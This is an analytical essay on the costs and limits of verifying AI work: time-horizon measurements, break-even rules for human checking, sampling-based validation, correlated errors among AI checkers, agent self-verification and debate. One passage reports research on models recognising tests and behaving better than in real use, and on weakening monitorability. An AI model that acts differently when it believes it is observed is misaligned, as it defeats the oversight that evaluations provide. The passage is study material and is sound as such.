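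Hamilton's curves help explain the faster pace. Human success falls more gradually with task length than the model's does, and the two curves meet at a shallow angle, so a small improvement in the model moves the crossing a long way. If people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a k of 0.37, and a model has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a k of 0.6, the curves cross at about 9 hours. Doubling the model's 50% horizon to 6 hours moves the crossing to about 56 hours.

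As the curves get closer together, the task length at which they cross can become absurdly large. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, by the proposal's author, gives an example in its title that equals about 845,000 years. It concedes that the horizons depend heavily on the human results, but argues that the date of parity does not. Using a stronger group of people moved that date only from early to late 2026.

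METR's testers are a modest standard because they were new to the tasks and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. An employee who knows the project and can ask a colleague would presumably fail less often.

The comparison helps somebody who has to choose between a person and a model, like the patient choosing between a diagnostic system and a physician, but it doesn't show that either can go unchecked. In the example, the human-relative horizon grows sixfold, from 9 hours to 56, but the success rate of both the person and the model at that horizon falls from 26% to 7%. Organisations seldom let one person do 56 hours of important work without review, and they have no reason to drop the review for a model that is only as reliable.

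### How accurate are the horizons?

The growth rate of METR's time horizons has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from each other.

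Some corrections would lengthen the horizons and others would shorten them. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if most people give up on it. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's check on noisy task lengths suggests that correcting for the noise might cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler also points out that if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short, which could bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

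A small test is also easy to tune for, deliberately or not. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the ranking of the best models in 2025 was decided by tasks of one to four hours, that there were only 14 of them, and that their topics were public. A reader replied that this couldn't explain a trend that had lasted six years and also appeared in other datasets. When METR later removed the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed little, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. The model's high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate, so the drop is better explained by the small number of long tasks than by tuning.

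None of these corrections comes close to the uncertainty about the 99% horizon, where the choice of curve alone makes a twentyfold difference.

### Long tasks in real research

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave figures on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these figures, and similar ones from Google, with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

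The trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available in September. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

Naam's comparison infers the implied horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index of capabilities, not from METR measurements, and many of them lie beyond the range that METR considers reliable. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15% of an agent's assignments are impossible, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which can drastically shorten its 80% horizon without any change in its skill. Impossible assignments still matter when deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, because it may hand in something anyway.

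The same agents can do much longer tasks when the required success rate is 50%. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Raising the required success rate from about half to 80% therefore seems to shorten the tasks they can do by a factor of ten or more. The factor would be three under a constant hazard and between six and seven under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

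The kind of work may explain much of this spread. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on whether a model's training was going as planned, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. A project that needed one task of each kind would succeed only about 20% of the time if the failures were independent. Halving the failure rate on the training checks would raise that to about 22%, whereas giving the inference code to a competent engineer could raise it to nearly 79%.

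## What does checking cost, and when does it cancel the gain?

A better agent doesn't save its user much time if a person still has to check everything it produces. The sceptical argument ends with the claim that checking a model's work is either impossible or takes about as much effort as doing the work. Even when checking takes that much effort, it doesn't always cancel the gain, because the gain also depends on the alternative to using the model.

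### Two break-even rules

Someone who has an output in hand, and would otherwise use it as it is, should check it first if

e × d × L > c

where

- e is the error rate;
- d is the share of errors that the check catches;
- L is the loss avoided by catching an error, after the cost of correcting it;
- c is the cost of the check.

Suppose an agent drafts invoices and gets 5% of them wrong. A clerk who reads them catches 80% of the errors, and each catch saves $500. Reading an invoice is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500, or $20. If a better agent gets only 0.5% wrong, reading an invoice is worth $2, and a company that pays the clerk $10 per invoice loses money by checking.

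Someone who is choosing between delegating a task and doing it by hand needs a different rule. If they intend to check the result, delegating pays when

c + e × r < D

where r is the cost of redoing a failed task and D is the cost of doing the task by hand. This assumes that the check catches every error and that instructing and running the model costs almost nothing.

Suppose a person can do a task in 60 minutes. If checking the model's version takes 50 minutes, and one version in five needs a full redo, delegating takes 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 62 minutes on average, which is slower than doing the task alone. If only 1% of versions needed a redo, the average would still be 50.6 minutes, because every version has to be checked.

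| Length of the check | Average total at 20% errors | Average total at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 62 minutes | 50.6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 22 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| 1 minute | 13 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

With a 50-minute check, even a perfect model would save only 10 minutes. Shortening the check to 10 minutes saves another 40 at any error rate. So once errors are rare, the time spent checking limits the gain. Errors aren't yet rare in many office tasks, since none of the six models Hong tested met Epoch's standard for its employees, and rework still takes up much of the time.

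The remaining way to save time is to stop checking. At a 1% error rate, a 50-minute check that catches every error is worthwhile only if each error caught saves more than 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. Such a check is worthwhile for few emails but many bridge designs.

In superhuman work, nobody can do the task by hand, so a failed attempt leads to another attempt by the model and another check. If half the attempts fail independently and each check takes 50 minutes, a good result takes 100 minutes of checking on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the result. A laboratory might happily spend a year testing a drug that no chemist could have designed. Slow checking is therefore no objection to superhuman work if a check exists and the result is valuable enough.

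### Rare errors are easy to miss

The share of errors that a person catches varies. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Feigh calls the time and mental effort of checking AI output the "verification burden" and draws on decades of research into why people find this work difficult. Airport security screeners, for example, miss unusual threats more often than common ones, because after many harmless bags they readily conclude that there is no threat.

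If reviewers of AI output also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, the value of checking falls faster than the error rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors when 10% of outputs are wrong, but only 50% when 1% are. The error rate has fallen tenfold, but the reviewer now catches 5 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 80, a sixteenfold drop, and each check takes as long as before.

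Reviewers also start with less knowledge of the work than an author would have. A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. Text that is easy to read also seems more credible, which is a problem because models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Feigh cites a study in which seeing an AI system's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, and superhuman work consists largely of hard questions.

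People also don't always correct the errors they find. In research on AI-generated suggestions, they were less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it took more work. Many of these studies predate current models, and Feigh doesn't claim that they establish a universal "tax" on AI work. But they suggest that a company can't assume its reviewers will catch most errors unless it measures how many they catch.

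Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Skipping the check can be sensible when little is at stake, but people also skip checks that would have been worth doing. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte Australia had to apologise for a A$440,000 government report that contained multiple AI-generated errors.

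One reason people skip worthwhile checks is that they often don't bear the loss themselves. Suppose a $20 check would prevent an average of $40 in damage, but three-quarters of the damage would fall on customers. Checking would save the company only $10, less than the check costs, so it doesn't check. Catalini and colleagues argue that liability rules and compulsory insurance could correct this by making the company pay for the whole loss.

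### The race between two costs

Catalini and colleagues also built a model of what happens to a whole economy when automation gets cheaper and checking doesn't. Each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

where H is the amount of information the task requires, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a company's private knowledge. Doubling the computing power halves this cost. The cost to verify is

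c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the expert's experience. The feedback delay is the time until the true outcome appears, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler detects but years for an investment in a start-up. A long delay is expensive in this model even if reading the proposal takes an hour, because whoever approves the investment remains responsible until the outcome is known.

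More experienced experts judge outcomes sooner, but they also earn higher wages. If wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5, doubling a reviewer's experience multiplies the wage by 2.8. The reviewer works twice as fast, but each check still costs 41% more.

A task is cheap to automate if the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the human wage. It is affordable to verify if the cost of checking it, c_H, is below the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay for the check. Together, these two conditions divide work into four zones.

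| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, agents can do 60 cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 35 are in both groups. The gap is 10 percentage points, but 25 tasks are in the runaway risk zone, where companies have a reason to use agents but no affordable way to check their work. The gap understates the risk because it subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to verify but agents can't yet do cheaply.

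More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to get harder at the same time, because people learn to check work by doing routine tasks, and agents are taking over those tasks. In their model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If automation halves that time, experience eventually halves, and at a given wage every check costs twice as much. Experts' corrections and review notes also become training data for the systems that replace them.

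In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang (2026) describe how this could happen faster. Overloaded expert reviewers may resign, and the junior colleagues who replace them may be more willing to trust AI-generated work and sign it off quickly. The organisation would then approve more work per hour while catching fewer errors.

### What has happened in workplaces

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026) that the burden of checking depends on how the task is structured. In a large study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, and by much more for novices. The tasks were standardised, so workers could easily judge the assistant's suggestions.

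Frey contrasts this with METR's trial from early 2025, the best-known evidence that checking can cancel the gain. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet the developers believed AI had made them faster. Frey attributes the slowdown largely to the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The trial measured whole tasks, so the 19% doesn't reflect checking time alone.

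The result of METR's first study is also dated. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR study, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who returned from the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 newcomers (interval from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

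The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part. METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound, but it considers the evidence so weak that it is redesigning the study.

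METR's newest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how using either one compares with working without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because anyone can time the program to check whether it runs faster.

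A company doesn't necessarily get faster when its individual workers do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of 300 million events such as code changes and meetings. It compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review.

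Chen and Stratton found a small rise in the number of work items the firms completed, but they couldn't distinguish it from zero, and they rule out a rise above 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. If a team can review 100 changes a week and its agents raise submissions to 123, the extra 23 wait in a queue, and the team may clear fewer than 100 if its reviewers have to send more back.

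The result depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed the same way. Counting completed items could also understate progress if the items had become larger, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that they had. The data end in March 2026, so they provide little evidence about agents released since then.

### Does checking have to take human time?

The code-review evidence fits the model of Catalini and colleagues well. Their larger claim is that human time will keep limiting verification however much computing power grows, and part of that claim is true by definition. When a check becomes automatic, as when a program has to pass a unit test (a small automatic test of one part of the code), they count it as execution instead of verification. Verification is then whatever still needs a person, and how much work that leaves is an open question that the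 definition doesn't settle.

Catalini and colleagues do allow for "easy verification", where checking an answer takes much less effort than understanding how the system found it. Their examples are protein structures and mathematical proofs. They also consider letting AI systems check each other, which would make verification cheaper as computing power grows, but expect the systems to share blind spots. Their model represents this with a large penalty, which they assume rather than measure.

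METR's study of research at Anthropic is some evidence against a tight limit, because its results would be surprising if human review had already capped what AI could contribute. In the 11-week study, summarised by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which Catalini and colleagues would place in the safe zone anyway.

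A more serious problem is that, in the model, an agent's work adds to production only if people can afford to verify it. Even a system that was right every time would therefore contribute nothing outside the safe zone. Catalini and colleagues agree that companies will have to check samples, because reviewers can't keep up with the volume, but they treat this as rationing that lowers the verified share. Yet a random sample large enough to establish the error rate of a million outputs is also large enough for a billion outputs of the same kind, so the human time needed for this sort of checking doesn't have to grow with the amount of work.

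### Do people double-check their colleagues?

Most people don't verify everything a colleague tells them, and some AI users cite this to defend not checking everything a model tells them. They treat the model as a somewhat less trustworthy colleague and give its statements a little less weight. This works well when a mistake does little harm or is quickly noticed. If a model describes a menu option that doesn't exist, the user finds out by opening the menu.

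People usually reply that a colleague who doesn't know a tax rule will normally say so, while a model may answer as fluently as if it did know. That reply is stronger for some models than for others. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon rarely guessed when it didn't know, but Claude Fable 5.2 guessed so often that a colleague who did the same would soon lose people's trust.

Colleagues also answer for their mistakes, and they make different mistakes from one another, whereas a thousand copies of one model might all misread the same clause. Organisations still check colleagues' work when errors would be serious. Programmers review each other's code, and in many breast-screening programmes two radiologists read every scan.

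The comparison is still useful because people usually trust a colleague after seeing that person's earlier work and learning which questions they can handle. A company can collect far more of the same kind of evidence about a model.

### Checking the system instead of each output

To validate a system, its owner picks random cases from the work it will do, finds the right answers by an independent method and counts the system's errors. If there are few enough, the owner uses later outputs without checking each one.

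Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checked cases with no errors, by the 3/n rule. If there is one error, it takes about 47,000 cases. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 30,000 cases and so needing a larger sample.

If each check takes 50 minutes, 30,000 checks take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. That averages 1.5 minutes per output if the system produces a million outputs, but if it produces only 30,000, it is as much work as checking every one. Validation therefore suits work that a system repeats many times, such as reading scans or processing claims. It helps much less with a single corporate strategy or scientific theory, where the owner can only point to the system's record on other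 problems and argue that they were similar.

An average error rate can also hide a higher rate on one type of case. A type that makes up 1% of the work will appear about 300 times among the 30,000. Even if the system gets all 300 right, that supports only the claim that its error rate on this type is below 1%. To support the stricter claim for every type, the owner has to test each type separately.

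Breast screening shows what this approach can achieve. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software rated the risk of cancer, and usually only the scans with the highest ratings went to two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

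| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share missed at screening | 19.5% | 26.2% |

The AI-supported method did not cause more false alarms, and interim results showed that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference. Such cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size can't measure their rate precisely.

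The method only had to do at least as well as existing practice, which is an easier target when existing practice makes many errors. Nobody had to show that the software's errors were rarer than 1 in 10,000, and about a fifth of the cancers still went undetected at screening. The trial validated a combination of software and radiologists, so it doesn't show that the software could read scans alone.

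The trial was possible because doctors eventually learn whether a scan was read correctly. Further tests show whether a suspicious scan was a false alarm, and many missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening. Other hospitals can use the result without repeating the trial if their patients, equipment and software are similar enough.

### When a good record misleads

Language models usually change more often than medical software does. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within months of each other. A new version can make more errors than the old one, as 5.1 did, so each needs at least some new evidence. The work can also change. A company that sees a model handle 30,000 routine contracts without an error will be tempted to give it unusual ones, which the record doesn't cover.

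Regular sampling can detect such changes quickly when they are large. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A reviewer who checks 100 random outputs a day has a 63% chance of seeing an error on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. But a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take the same reviewer months to notice.

Sampling fails when reviewers can't recognise errors. If they catch only half of them, the owner needs 60,000 cases with no detected errors to support a claim that would take 30,000 with perfect reviewers. If they never catch a certain kind of error, no number of cases will reveal it. This is the main obstacle to validating superhuman work. A reviewer who can't tell whether a proposed strategy is good can't learn the system's error rate by reading 30,000 of them. The owner has to wait to see how the strategies turn out, and by the time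 enough results have arrived, the model will be long out of date.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. UK AISI found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the institute's staged scenarios from records of real use. This result doesn't show how often models notice a test without being asked.

A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out whether recognition affects behaviour. Researchers looked for signs of test awareness inside the network, and another model judged whether these signs were connected to a concrete choice. It found a connection in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness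 changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

Recognising a test helps a model more when the test measures conduct than when it measures knowledge. Recognising a trivia quiz doesn't give a model the answers, but a model that recognises a staged opportunity to cheat can decline it. Similarly, an agent that skips tedious steps in ordinary work might complete them all in a test. Closer monitoring could expose the difference, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

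Instead of staging tests, owners can check a sample of real work that they choose only after the model has finished. The model then cannot treat the sampled cases differently. But the system must already be in use, so any serious error outside the sample reaches the people who rely on it.

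## Can AI systems check each other's work?

If a second model could do the checking, the cost would fall with the price of computing, and a company could afford to check every output. How much this helps depends on how many errors the second model catches and whether it misses the same errors as other checks.

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, and a checker passes 30% of the wrong ones and 95% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 outputs, the checker passes 30 of the 100 wrong ones and 855 of the 900 correct ones, so 3.4% of the outputs it passes are wrong.

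A second checker that is as good as the first then examines the 885 accepted outputs. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it passes 9 of the 30 wrong outputs and about 812 of the correct ones, and the error rate falls to 1.1%. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 885 and the error rate stays at 3.4%, though the owner probably feels safer.

Each independent check cuts the odds of an error to about a third. Six in a row would leave about one error in 9,000 accepted outputs, but they would also reject about a quarter of the correct work.

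### When checking is easier than producing

A model can be better at checking work than producing it when mistakes are easier to find than to avoid. For example, a checker can reject a program after finding one input that makes it fail. The checker may also have evidence the author lacked, such as the result of running the program.

These methods don't help check a fact like a stranger's birthday. A model that hasn't learned the date can't recognize a wrong one, and a second model with similar training data probably hasn't learned it either.

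*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models, with up to 72 billion weights, on nine sets of problems. It measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example above, the first checker's gain is 96.6% − 90%, or 6.6 percentage points.

Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from a different family of models. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical problems. Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own answers. They accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that they or models from the same family had written.

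One reason may be that newer models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from one recent model family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. A second check by the same model is unlikely to reveal an error that its first check missed.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking each other can create false confidence, because systems with shared blind spots approve the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models, provides good evidence that models share blind spots. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate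 models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

These similarities greatly reduce the value of a large panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

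where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is better than the panel's overall accuracy but well below the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same ability. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the items.

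Mathematics leaves less room for interpretation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 math problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could be right more than 94.8% of the time. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of problems, so testing models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key would raise it.

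The newest replication, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families reduces this overlap. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

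Applying the formula to the earlier example shows why mixing model families helps so little. The table assumes that 10% of outputs are wrong and that each checker passes 95% of correct work independently of the other.

| Errors each checker misses | Correlation between misses | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 1.7% |
| 30% | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1.2% |

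Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about an eighth of the errors. Using checkers that miss 20% of errors instead of 30%, at the same correlation, removes about two-fifths.

Lu and colleagues found a large benefit from mixing model families, but their checkers judged answers that another model had written. A checker closely related to that model might well have written the same wrong answer. In the newer experiment, neither model had written the claims, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. There is therefore a stronger case for keeping the writing and checking models separate than for using two checkers from different companies.

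An owner can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking models about both a claim and its opposite. For example, a model that agrees that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. On three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but this test could prove only 2% to 11% false. The test can't detect errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a well-trained checker is most likely to fail.

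Comparing how models write may help in choosing models that make more independent errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' texts compress together, which indicates how much structure the texts share. Pairs with less shared structure tended to have fewer wrong answers in common on all ten families of unrelated benchmarks. Panels of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels. The reduction would be far larger if the models' errors were independent.

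### Agents that check their own work

An agent that writes programs can check them by running them, which gives it evidence beyond its own opinion. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times.

For each run, the researchers used language models to find the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. They then rebuilt that solution in a fresh copy of the computer environment and graded it with the benchmark's official test. This let them see whether the agent's own check was right.

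| Measure | Average for the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Solutions with a reported error that really were wrong | 92.7% |
| Solutions that passed the check and really were correct | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired by the end | 49.4% |

When an agent reported an error, it was usually right, but only slightly more than half of the solutions it passed were correct. The main reason is that only 32% of the first solutions were correct. The checks missed 39% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of correct ones, which is only somewhat worse than the check in the opening example. If 90% of first solutions had been correct, a pass from the same check would have been right about 95% of the time. A pass is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, which is a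 problem for superhuman work.

Stronger models found a smaller share of their own errors but repaired a larger share of those they found. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong solutions and repaired 75% of the ones it detected, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected 70% and repaired 24%. The errors GPT-5.5 still made were probably subtler.

Even so, continuing to work after their first solution raised the agents' average accuracy from 32% to 57%, and GPT-5.5's from 49% to 79%. Training can also improve this later work. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and fix a smaller model's first solutions, then trained the smaller model on these demonstrations. The success rates of three small models rose by 10 to 17 percentage points.

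### How much does the check itself contribute?

A product that includes a check may get most of its reliability from something else. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) separately evaluates the parts of Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. The evaluation comes from the company that sells Leni.

The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.25% alone on 400 spreadsheet tasks, according to a public leaderboard. Better instructions and supporting software raised the score to 89.75%, and the check raised it to 91.25%. The check therefore accounted for only 1.5 points of the 11-point gain.

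This check uses a separate program to recalculate the spreadsheet and a small, specially trained model to compare the values with the task. It flagged 8 of the 40 wrong spreadsheets it examined and none of the correct ones, and the agent repaired 6 of the 8. Among the spreadsheets that passed, 8% were wrong, compared with 10% before the check.

Dastidar gives a formula for how much a check changes the success rate:

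gain = (1 − p) × c × r − p × f × b

where

- p is the success rate without the check;
- c is the share of errors that the check catches;
- r is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs;
- f is the share of correct work that the check wrongly flags;
- b is the share of those false alarms in which the agent's "repair" breaks correct work.

For Leni, the first part is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points, and the second is zero because there were no false alarms. The averages for the ten terminal agents give about 0.68 × 0.61 × 0.49, or 20 points, before subtracting any damage from false alarms. Checking contributed far more for the terminal agents because they made many more errors and found a larger share of them.

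When Opus 4.6 checked the spreadsheets it had just written, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. The result fits the evidence against self-checking, but it comes from single runs. Dastidar also didn't test a large model that hadn't written the spreadsheets, so the small checker's advantage could come from its special training rather than its independence.

### The cost of checking between steps

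In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated how much work it takes to stop errors from spreading through a long task by checking each step. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each attempt at a step wrong with probability ε, and a check takes c_v times as much work as an attempt. The agent repeats each step until the verifier accepts it.

Each attempt and its check cost 1 + c_v. A perfect verifier accepts only correct attempts, so each step takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average. The expected cost of the whole task is therefore

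n(1 + c_v)/(1 − ε)

If a task has 100 steps with a 1% error rate per step, and a check takes as much work as an attempt, an agent that checks each step and retries failures uses about 202 units of work and always succeeds. One unit is the work of one attempt. Without checks, the agent would use 100 units and succeed 37% of the time. If it checked only the final result and started again after each failure, it would use about 276 units on average. At a 5% error rate, starting again would take about 17,000 units, while checking each step would take 211.

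An imperfect verifier makes the agent redo some correct steps and lets some wrong ones through. If it accepts a wrong attempt with probability p_a and rejects a right one with probability p_r, the share of attempts it accepts is

s = (1 − ε)(1 − p_r) + ε × p_a

The expected cost becomes n(1 + c_v)/s, and a share ε × p_a/s of the accepted steps is wrong. The next table applies these formulas to the same 100-step task, using the checker from the opening example, which misses 30% of errors and rejects 5% of correct work. With several checks, the agent accepts a step only if the step passes every one.

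| Independent checks per step | Chance that all 100 steps are right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100 |
| One | 73% | 212 |
| Two | 90% | 335 |
| Three | 97% | 471 |

If the extra checks missed the same errors as the first, the chance of success would stay at 73% no matter how many the agent used. The formulas also assume that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied sharply between steps. A step that has failed once may therefore be unusually hard, and retrying it may take more attempts than the formulas predict.

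An agent can save money by checking less often. If it checks after every k steps and redoes the whole segment when a perfect verifier finds an error, the cheapest k is roughly √(c_v/ε). In the 100-step example, the agent should check about every ten steps, which costs 122 units instead of 202. If checks cost four times as much, it should check about half as often.

This rule worked well in a test with 16-step chains, on which GPT-6 Astra got about 5% of steps wrong. Zhao and colleagues calculated in advance that the agent should check every four steps. With those checks, it completed 99 of 100 new chains at the cost they had forecast, compared with 51 of 100 in a separate set without checks. However, an ordinary program did part of the checking, so the test is stronger evidence for the cost formula than for using models as verifiers.

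Dividing a task into checked steps increases the amount of text the model has to process. An agent that worked through 70 chains of linked mathematics problems step by step, with checks, got every link right. A single call to the same model got 65 of the 70 final answers right with less than half as much input text.

### Debate with a weaker judge

For superhuman work, the only available judge may be less capable than the system it judges. In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker person or model decides between them. A judge that couldn't find the flaw in a 200-page analysis may still be able to confirm that a table on page 73 doesn't add up once a debater points to it.

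Debate works only if the judge can understand the decisive point and isn't too easily misled by a bad argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that dishonest debaters could win if the judge makes systematic errors. The debaters must also know something the judge doesn't. In one earlier experiment, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

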